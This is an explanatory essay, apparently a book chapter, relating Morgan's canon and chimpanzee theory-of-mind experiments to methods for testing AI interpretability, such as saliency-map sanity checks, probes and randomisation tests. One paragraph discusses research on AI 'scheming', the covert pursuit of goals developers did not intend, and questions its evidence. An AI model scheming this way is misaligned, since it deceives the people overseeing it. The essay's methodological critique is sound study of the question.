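Morgan began his own defence with the problem that we know only one kind of mind at first hand. He considered three ways a dog's mind might compare with ours. The dog might match us in the lowest faculty, fall somewhat short in the next and lack the highest. It might have all our faculties, each reduced in the same proportion. Or each faculty might be stronger or weaker than ours independently of the others. Morgan thought the last most likely, since natural selection develops whatever helps a species in its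 own way of life. He also held that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so a given species may not have evolved the higher ones yet. We should therefore not assume that it has them without good reason.

That conclusion is sound but weaker than the canon. If faculties vary independently, we are no more justified in assuming that the dog lacks reason than that it has it. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) think that philosophers have underrated the argument, because Morgan also assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Suppose that trial and error is enough for opening gates. Then the dog can learn to open them whether or not it can reason, and reason would not have evolved for that task, so the trick with the latch is no evidence of reason.

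The argument is good if we grant its assumptions, and Clatterbuck and Sober mainly want to show where it fits in Morgan's thought, not to defend it. It has an obvious gap, since a faculty might evolve because it helps with hunting, and the animal might then use it to open gates as well. Morgan's clause about independent evidence covers that case, but only if someone has studied how the animal hunts.

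### Objections to the canon

Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal both argued that evolutionary history sometimes favours explaining behaviour by a higher mental process. Fitzpatrick sets out their argument in *Against Morgan's Canon*. Suppose that people and chimpanzees behave alike in some situation, and that people do so by reasoning. If chimpanzees reason too, one change in a common ancestor accounts for both species. If chimpanzees use some other process, evolution had to produce two mechanisms. De Waal calls the refusal to see such likenesses between ourselves and other animals "anthropodenial".

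Counting evolutionary changes is less decisive than it looks. Humans and chimpanzees might both have inherited the lower mechanism from their common ancestor, with humans later acquiring reasoning as well, and that history also involves only one new development. Shared ancestry makes reasoning more plausible in chimpanzees than in honeybees, but the behaviour itself still has to be tested.

Fitzpatrick wants to abandon the canon. He distinguishes several versions of it, two of them common. On the conservative version, a researcher whose data fit both explanations should accept the lower one. This leads to what he calls "armchair denialism", where someone thinks of a lower explanation that fits the data and concludes, without further testing, that it is true. His example is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued that since simpler processes could explain the experiments, animals probably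 can't monitor their own thinking. On the milder version, which Fitzpatrick calls restraining, the researcher may suspend judgement but must not accept the higher explanation while a lower one is available.

Fitzpatrick objects to the restraining version because scientists can almost never rule out every alternative, and because the rule demands extra care only for the more demanding explanation. Psychologists once assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, though they had not established this by experiment. He also thinks that a default explanation escapes scrutiny. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that standard models of associative learning cannot explain even the standard conditioning experiments, yet researchers still treat such learning as an easy explanation for almost anything. A strict rule might also have stopped good work. Karl von Frisch needed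 decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing, and throughout that time there was a less demanding explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers.

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with "evidentialism", the view that we should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, regardless of which one attributes higher mental processes. This evidence includes background knowledge, so the small size of fruit flies' brains can be a reason to doubt that they monitor their own thoughts. Sober similarly holds that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

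As a rule about what to believe, this rule is better than the canon, but it gives less protection against a bias that observers don't notice in themselves. Von Osten would have said that he was following the evidence about his horse. A researcher also can't learn from either rule how to devise an experiment like Pfungst's.

### Do chimpanzees know what others see?

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing or wanting, to others. According to *Vicarious representation*, a theoretical paper on social cognition, the key experiment is one in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both can see one piece, but only the subordinate can see the other. The subordinate strongly prefers the piece that the dominant chimpanzee can't see.

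It is natural to say that the subordinate knows what the dominant sees. But it can only know this from things it can observe, such as which way the other is facing and whether anything stands between him and the food. It might be making either of these inferences:

- The line from his eyes to the food is clear, so he sees it, so he will take it.
- The line from his eyes to the food is clear, so he will take it.

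The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues argued that most experiments can't show whether an ape is reasoning about what another animal sees or only following rules about behaviour. Whatever cue leads the ape to "he sees it" could also lead it directly to "he will take it", so both accounts predict the same choice. A new experiment with a different cue doesn't help, because the sceptic can add a rule for that cue. The rules don't have to be crude, either. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, points out that an ape could reason with abstract categories of posture, such as "upright" and "supine", and still have no concept of a mental state.

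Researchers who think apes understand seeing reply that explaining the same behaviour without that understanding takes many more rules. Suppose five cues can show that a rival sees the food, and an ape can respond in four ways. Linking each cue directly to each response would take twenty rules. An ape that first concludes "he sees it" needs only nine links, five from the cues to that conclusion and four from it to the responses. The psychologist Andrew Whiten calls such a middle step an intervening variable. Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) reports that Call and Tomasello think chimpanzees already combine cues flexibly enough to count as having one. This is a fair argument for some middle step, but it doesn't show that the step is about seeing, since a category like "has a clear line to the food" would save just as many rules.

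Heyes proposed a better experiment. Chimpanzees first try on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. One pair is opaque, and the wearer can see through the other. The opaque pair has red rims for half of the animals and blue rims for the rest. The chimpanzees never see anyone else wear either pair.

The chimpanzees also learn a game with two trainers and four containers. One trainer leaves the room and the other stays while a third person puts food in a container. Each trainer then points to a container, and the chimpanzee gets a reward if it follows the one who stayed. In occasional test trials both trainers stay, one in red goggles and one in blue. On these trials the reward doesn't depend on the choice, so the chimpanzee can't learn the right answer from it.

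An ape that follows the trainer in see-through goggles has to draw on what happened when it wore the goggles itself. It cannot be using a rule about rims and behaviour, because it has never seen what people do in red or blue goggles. Heyes also planned to check that the goggles look alike, by trying to train other chimpanzees to tell opaque from see-through pairs with rims of the same colour. She expected people to find flaws in the design, and there is at least one. A chimpanzee could still be using a rule about lines, though a much more sophisticated one than "follow the face". It could learn that red goggles block the line between eyes and objects, and treat a trainer wearing them like anyone else whose line is blocked.

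The early results conflicted. Vonk and Povinelli, who used buckets with visors instead of goggles, reported that chimpanzees failed. Meltzoff and Brooks ran a similar test on 18-month-old children, using blindfolds that all looked opaque from outside. Children whose blindfolds had blocked their view followed a blindfolded adult's gaze less than children who had been able to see through theirs.

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) adapted the children's test for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. An experimenter held a mask to her face and turned towards one of two targets. The chimpanzees looked at the correct target in about 60 percent of trials, whether they had experienced the mask as opaque or as see-through. On this evidence, they did not use their own experience of the mask.

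The researchers then turned the task into a competition. An experimenter sat between two boxes of food. She had already shown that she would take away any food she saw the chimpanzee reaching for. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a fly-screen lid that looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side when closed, though the chimpanzee had been able to see through it when it was open. The experimenter could see through it either way. The chimpanzees now preferred to steal from the opaque box. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze may take a chimpanzee so little time and effort that it happens automatically, whatever the animal knows. If they had stopped after the first experiment, they would have had a careful negative result and missed an ability that most of the same animals later showed.

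Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, relied on apes' eye movements instead of asking them to make choices. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans, according to ZME Science's *Great apes can tap into other points of view to anticipate actions*. Some apes learned that a barrier was opaque and others that it was translucent, though it looked the same from a distance. All of them then watched a video in which a man saw an object go under one of two boxes and then hid behind the barrier. While he was hidden, someone moved the object to the other box and then took it away. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked in advance at the box where he had last seen the object.

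Both groups watched the same man make the same movements, so a rule about his movements can't explain why they differed. The rule about blocked lines of sight might still explain it, if it also covers where people search after their view has been blocked. But an ape following that rule would have to keep track of what others have had in view and when, and it is not obvious what understanding it would still lack. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello's 2008 conclusion that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably don't understand false beliefs. Kano's results put the claim about false beliefs in doubt. Animals can also fail such a test, as dogs did in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

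### Comparing animals with an inflated human

Buckner noticed that the dispute over chimpanzees had deepened as the experiments accumulated, and he thinks definitions are partly to blame. Penn and Povinelli require an animal with a theory of mind to represent mental states explicitly and reason about them across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with one another. Buckner calls the mistake "anthropofabulation", combining anthropocentrism, which here means setting the standard for an ability at the human level, with our habit of confabulating about how well we think. He also finds it in work on memory, where sceptics require an animal to replay past experiences consciously, although people reconstruct much of what they remember and invent some of it.

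Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume, who held that if people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. Researchers should therefore be as sceptical about people as about animals, and should test them under similar conditions. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch, who found that nearly every comparison had been unfair in some way. Researchers had compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging people, for example, and tested children with a parent nearby but apes without one.

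The same mistake is easy to make with the question about Dallas. Most Americans who answer "Austin" have probably just remembered it, without first thinking of Texas. If skipping the intermediate step meant that a language model didn't know the answer, these people wouldn't know it either. But if the claim is that the model works out the capital in two steps, it is fair to require two steps, even if people seldom take them. Buckner's argument is about where to set the standard for an ability, and it doesn't show that any animal or network meets that standard.

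### The lesson for AI

In 2021 Buckner extended the argument to neural networks. Critics had said that the networks need too much data, break too easily, are inscrutable, and exploit loopholes instead of solving problems. He replied that these criticisms often compare networks with a flattering picture of people. For example, a child who is said to learn what a chair is from just a few chairs has seen each of them from many angles for hours.

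In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) cite Buckner's point that researchers should not fight one bias by entrenching another, and describe two ways researchers underrate language models. They want models and people to be compared as fairly as comparative psychologists try to compare species. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had received neither. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

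In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers took this for a newly coined word, though she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but he changed his mind after studying the videotapes, because so much of Nim's signing copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming, where researchers rely on anecdotes, attribute human traits too readily, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for.

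These faults are just as possible in research on reasoning, where a striking transcript can have the same effect as the story about the swan. But a transcript is easier to check. Nobody could repeat Washoe's encounter with the swan under the same conditions, whereas researchers can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, or change its details, much as if they had shown Washoe a duck on dry land.

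Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a method that works on any species because it needs only a record of choices. People and language models played an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that adapts to the player, decides whether to inspect. The researchers then tested which strategy best predicted each player's choices, from repeating choices that had been rewarded to anticipating how the employer would react to one's own moves. The most sophisticated strategy best predicted people's choices. GPT-5, one of the models tested, earned about as much as people did.

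The researchers also told three other models to predict the employer's move before choosing. All three then earned more, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so anyone who looked only at the payoffs might have credited it with insight into its opponent. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped some models partly by making them less predictable.

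### Which supports of the canon survive?

According to the historian Gregory Radick, whose argument the Open Encyclopedia summarises, Morgan was at first influenced by the philologist Max Müller's claim that there is no reason without language. On this view, animals could not reason because they lack language. This early support for Morgan's canon doesn't carry over to language models, because they are fluent.

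Morgan's evolutionary argument is a little stronger, because training resembles natural selection in one respect: it favours whatever reduces the error on the examples. If a network can do that by memorising answers, we might expect it never to acquire a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a counterexample. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised answers, then developed a general method while the memorised answers were still interfering with its performance, and later lost those answers. The lower process came first, as Morgan would have expected, but the fact that memorised answers were enough for the training examples did not show that the network had no general method.

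Sober and de Waal's objection also fails, since networks and people have no common ancestor from which both could have inherited reasoning. Language models learn from human writing, but this is a poor substitute for common ancestry because training rewards a model for producing the words a person would have written, by whatever means. We should therefore expect human-sounding output whether or not the process behind it resembles ours, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of reasoning than it is in a chimpanzee.

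Parsimony does not clearly favour the less demanding explanation, because a process that seems less demanding can require more storage. A network could add two whole numbers from 0 to 999 by looking up the answer in a table or by using the method children learn at school. Looking up the answer seems less demanding, but the table needs a million entries, while the school method needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A researcher who wants the "simpler" explanation of a network that adds correctly therefore has to say whether she means the less demanding process or the one that takes less to store.

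The argument for the less demanding explanation that holds up best is that people over-attribute minds to animals such as dogs and horses, and language models give them more apparent evidence of a mind. Fitzpatrick's reply also holds up, since researchers can be too quick to call a network's success mere memorisation. Extra caution about claims of reasoning is sensible for anyone who finds a fluent answer persuasive, but it is no ground for concluding that the network doesn't reason.

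To show what changes when an investigator can look inside, Morgan imagined an intelligent chronometer studying other timepieces. If it can't open them, it has to explain how their hands move by analogy with its own mainspring, and it will be wrong about any clock that runs on weights. If it can open them, it finds that many are built much like itself and can reasonably suppose that they work the same way. But when it opens a kitchen clock and sees weights and a pendulum, it declines to give an opinion. Morgan recommended the same reserve about insects, whose nervous systems differ so much from ours.

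A neural network is at least as unlike us as an insect is, so Morgan might well have declined to give an opinion on its mental processes, as he did with insects. But the observer he imagined could only watch. Researchers can disable parts of a network, change its weights and run it again on the same input, which can provide independent evidence of the kind Morgan asked for in 1903. Where they have that evidence, they don't need to favour either the higher or the lower explanation by default. They do need to know that their tools would not find reasoning in every network.

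## Do saliency maps show what the network does or what the image contains?

In 2018, researchers ran a check of this kind on saliency maps, and the results raised doubts about them. The maps had been useful for exposing the copyright tags in the horse photographs. But a map may mark a horse because the network's output depends on those pixels, or because the method marks whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the network.

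### How to compute a saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows, such as "horse", and predicts the class with the highest score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps from the gradient of that score, which measures how fast it changes when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay the same. If S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then

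saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Suppose that for small changes to a photograph, the horse score behaves like 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0x₃. The map then gives the three pixels the values 3, 2 and 0. The coefficients differ from image to image because the network is not linear. A single backward pass through the network, called backpropagation, computes the values for all pixels.

Plain gradient maps are noisy, and later methods produce cleaner pictures:

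- Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. Wherever the calculation passes back through a unit that replaces negative sums with zero, the method replaces negative gradients with zero too.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so each filter's activations form a coarse grid over the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids and drops negative values, which leaves a blurry patch. Multiplying this by a guided backpropagation map gives a sharper picture, called Guided Grad-CAM.
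- Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline, often a black image, and brightens it step by step into the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The values add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the black image.

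### The randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and they proposed two tests.

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Researchers tested this on Inception v3, a trained image classifier, by randomising one block of layers at a time, starting nearest the output. They recomputed the maps after each block, and after 17 stages nothing the network had learned was left. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

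In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising, and these networks did no better than chance on new pictures. If a network trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

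The researchers compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. They calculated it both with and without the plus and minus signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. Maps of random noise scored close to zero on all of these measures.

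| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, in more scattered patches |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stayed visible, signs changed | Outline stayed visible, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Still marked most of the digit |

In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for the trained network as for one whose weights were all random, so anyone using that picture to check the trained network would have learned nothing about it.

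The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird was still recognisable in the maps after they randomised several blocks, and the rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Two of the method's inventors, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, had already objected on these grounds to an earlier version of the study. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests, because its maps were about as stable as those of guided backpropagation when measured by SSIM.

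### Why a map can resemble the image

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient for each pixel by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is also black, the map is zero across the background whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

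Guided backpropagation has a different problem. Earlier in 2018, Nie, Zhang and Patel had proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that it approximately reproduces the input image in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. For example, a patch might have two pixels, the left one bright (1) and the right one black (0). A random filter responds to this patch only if its left weight is positive, while its right weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Guided backpropagation in effect averages the filters that responded. The right weights cancel out, leaving a bright pixel next to a black one, as in the original patch. The plain gradient adds some of these filters and subtracts others, depending on the random weights in later layers, so it produces noise.

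Training makes the copy less complete, because the filters of a trained network let some image patches through, such as those with edges, and block others. But Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map still depended very little on the class they asked about. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed at all.

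Even the plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single filter, where its value at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge. They thought something similar might happen in deeper networks.

### What the critics changed

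Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had influenced the outcome. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map that marks the digit is correct for the trained network, but a random network could easily produce the same map. They designed tasks in which the correct map would look different. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but marked both objects when applied to a random one.

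So Adebayo and colleagues went too far in calling guided backpropagation independent of the model. But Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and relied on example pictures rather than measurements. Their result also fits the theory that guided backpropagation copies whatever the network's filters let through, since a network trained to ignore baboons may well have filters that block them. The map would then show something the network had learned, but not why it answered "espresso" rather than "banana".

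Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. Two maps of unrelated noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced random numbers would score very well. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may have raised the plain gradient's score.

They also pointed out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, and a good map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the old ones, so a good map should have stayed similar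 too. This explains why maps may change little in the early stages of the test, but it doesn't explain the X-ray example, where all the weights were random.

Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest. The regions picked out by guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation mattered more to the network's score than those picked out by the plain gradient or integrated gradients. This counts in favour of these methods, but a method that always marked the most conspicuous object would also do well, because blurring a horse lowers the score for "horse" in any competent classifier. Relevance propagation, which some of the researchers had helped invent, does badly in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers should use that test only to find out whether a map changes at all.

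In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. In one version, they removed the advantage of noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as expected. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to account for a small part of the difference.

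Their other version drops the comparison of pictures. It measures the entropy of a map, which is higher the more evenly its values are spread over their range, and calculates

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) ÷ entropy with trained weights

A higher score is better, on the theory that a network that has learned nothing should give a disordered map. By this measure guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the original order. This ranking may not show that guided backpropagation is better, because Nie and colleagues found that it reproduces the image in finer detail when the weights are random, and the extra detail might itself raise the entropy.

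All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tried produced maps that changed to some degree when the weights were random, so all ten pass a test that only checks whether the map changes. All ten also scored poorly, and in some settings Grad-CAM ranked below a map of random numbers. The test can still detect a method that ignores the network completely, but passing it is a weak reason to trust a method.

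### An impossibility theorem

A map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about how the output would change if part of the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods whose scores are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline. Scores are linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on a formula from game theory, have both properties.

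Suppose a bank's network estimates from income alone how likely the bank is to approve a loan. It gives 0.2 for the baseline, an income of zero, and 0.6 for an applicant who earns $40,000. Completeness requires income's score to equal the difference, 0.4. But the score is 0.4 whether the estimate is rising, flat or falling at $40,000, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning a little more would raise the estimate.

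The theorem extends this to inputs with many features. For any two ways a network might behave near an input, there are two networks that behave in those ways and give the feature the same score. In the worst case, no rule for reading the score does better than a coin toss, because the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present and the chance of ruling it out when it is absent add up to at most 1. The theorem applies to any class of networks flexible enough to contain such pairs, including ordinary neural networks.

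Because the worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, but people usually read saliency maps by region, so the results are weaker evidence against a claim such as "the horse matters" than against a claim about one pixel.

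Unlike the other two, the plain gradient is guaranteed to show correctly whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network again. In their example, with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time and never report it falsely.

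### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The randomisation test is now routine in evaluation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy version and also tests whether the map changes when researchers ask about a different class.

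The original version is also still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights from the top layer down, compares the maps' absolute values, and concludes from the low similarity that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) is more thorough, randomising from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. Shuffling single layers gave a correlation between old and new maps of about 0.1 for three layers and 0.92 for the fourth. The correlation alone can't show whether the method is insensitive to that layer or the network barely depends on it.

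*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable, a problem that testing a single network would not reveal. Neighbouring pixels usually carry much the same information, so two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. If retraining changes which pixels a network relies on, a faithful ranking has to change too, even if the network's answers stay the same.

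### From a map to a story about reasons

*Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016) reports that Guided Grad-CAM maps helped people establish trust in a network, and helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave the same answer. The maps must therefore have contained some information about the networks. But Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost unchanged after they randomised the network's weights, so someone could find such a map just as convincing when the network had learned nothing. They warn of confirmation bias in people who take highlighted edges for an explanation. A person who sees a bird's beak and wings marked can easily assume that the network noticed the beak, then the wings, and concluded that this was a bird.

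Even a perfect saliency map would not support that story, because it shows at most where the output is sensitive to the input. Researchers can also make these maps for text by scoring words instead of pixels. For the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good map would mark "Dallas" and "capital", since changing either word would change the answer. It would mark the same words whether the network had first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. The map can't show the intermediate step because "Texas" is not in the question.

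## What can be read out of a network with random weights?

A researcher who suspects that a language model worked out which state contains Dallas has to search the model's activations for a representation of Texas, usually with a probe. Probes often succeed, but they also succeed on untrained networks.

### How to train a probe

To build a probe for the state, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand questions about cities, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record with the correct state. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies every activation by a separate weight and adds up the products. It predicts the answer with the highest total. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on questions not used in training. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a layer between the activations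 and the answer, so it can learn more complicated relationships between the two.

If the property is a number, such as a city's latitude, researchers usually report

R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the true values)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

A probe can be highly accurate even if the network has not computed the property. As with Dallas and Texas, the information may already have been in the input, or the probe may have learned the link from its labelled examples.

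### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that sorted each word of a sentence into one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed. If "cat" drew "preposition", the correct answer for "cat" was "preposition" in every sentence. Knowing English is no help with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

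selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. It could memorise random labels so well that its high score on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the random labels fell to 80.6 percent and its accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

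They also passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy from that network and 96.6 percent from ELMo's second layer, so these scores alone showed almost no benefit from training. Control accuracy differed more, at about 76 percent for the untrained network and 65 percent for the trained layer. Individual words were harder to recognise in the trained layer, yet their parts of speech were just as easy to predict, which suggests that the probe was using something ELMo had learned. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the benefit of training was obvious without a control, because accuracy was 79.9 percent for the untrained network and 89.7 percent for ELMo's first layer.

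Selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise random labels more easily when the network's activations make words easy to distinguish. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that had the lowest selectivity on control tasks of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

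Researchers still use the measure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes tracked properties such as the nesting depth of a string of brackets. Most of the real probes were almost perfect, while control probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than a baseline that used only the position in the string. This is good evidence that the real probes had not memorised their answers, but probes trained on an untrained network might have scored just as well.

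### The dead salmon

The best-known case for testing a system that cannot have the ability in question comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what each person was feeling. They tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned space, for a change in signal while a photograph was showing. At a threshold that one voxel in a thousand would pass by chance, 16 of the 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity, but none passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

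In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had skipped this correction. *Go Figure*, a paper about scientific images, points out that the salmon was meant only to show the need to correct for multiple tests. People often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. They report such cases with saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods. In their simplest example, they gave random weights to BERT, a language model, and ran it on 300 film reviews. Many patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. As with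 the salmon, correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations.

A probe on the same random network also did better than guessing, because the network's activations contain real information about the reviews. The salmon's active voxels, by contrast, were noise, and a second scan would probably have produced different ones. Testing more reviews would only make the probe's success more certain, and a statistical correction wouldn't remove it. The researcher needs to find out whether the trained network does better than random ones.

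### The randomisation test

Méloux and colleagues make this comparison into a formal test. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score. She then gives the network new random weights B times, trains a fresh probe each time, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that scored at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

The real network is one of B + 1 candidates in the formula. If training had made no difference, each candidate would be equally likely to rank first, so the real network would do so by chance one time in B + 1.

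With 20 random networks (B = 20), if none does as well as the real one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the 0.05 threshold. If one does as well, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the result is still significant if four random networks do as well as the real one (p = 5/101, or about 0.0495). The test is valid for any B, but a larger B allows smaller p-values.

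Méloux and colleagues write that no "dead salmons", or false positives, can remain once the comparison randomises every weight. This is slightly too strong, because at a threshold of 0.05 a network that has learned nothing still passes the test one time in twenty. Anyone who tests each of BERT's twelve layers separately also needs to correct for multiple comparisons, as the salmon study recommended.

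The researcher can also randomise only part of the network. A language model starts by looking up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed anything, whereas keeping the embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers contributed. The two comparisons can give different results, so Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which one they used.

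### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, each with B = 100. In the sentiment task, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random versions. A sentence containing "awful" is probably negative, and a random network's activations still depend on which words are in the sentence.

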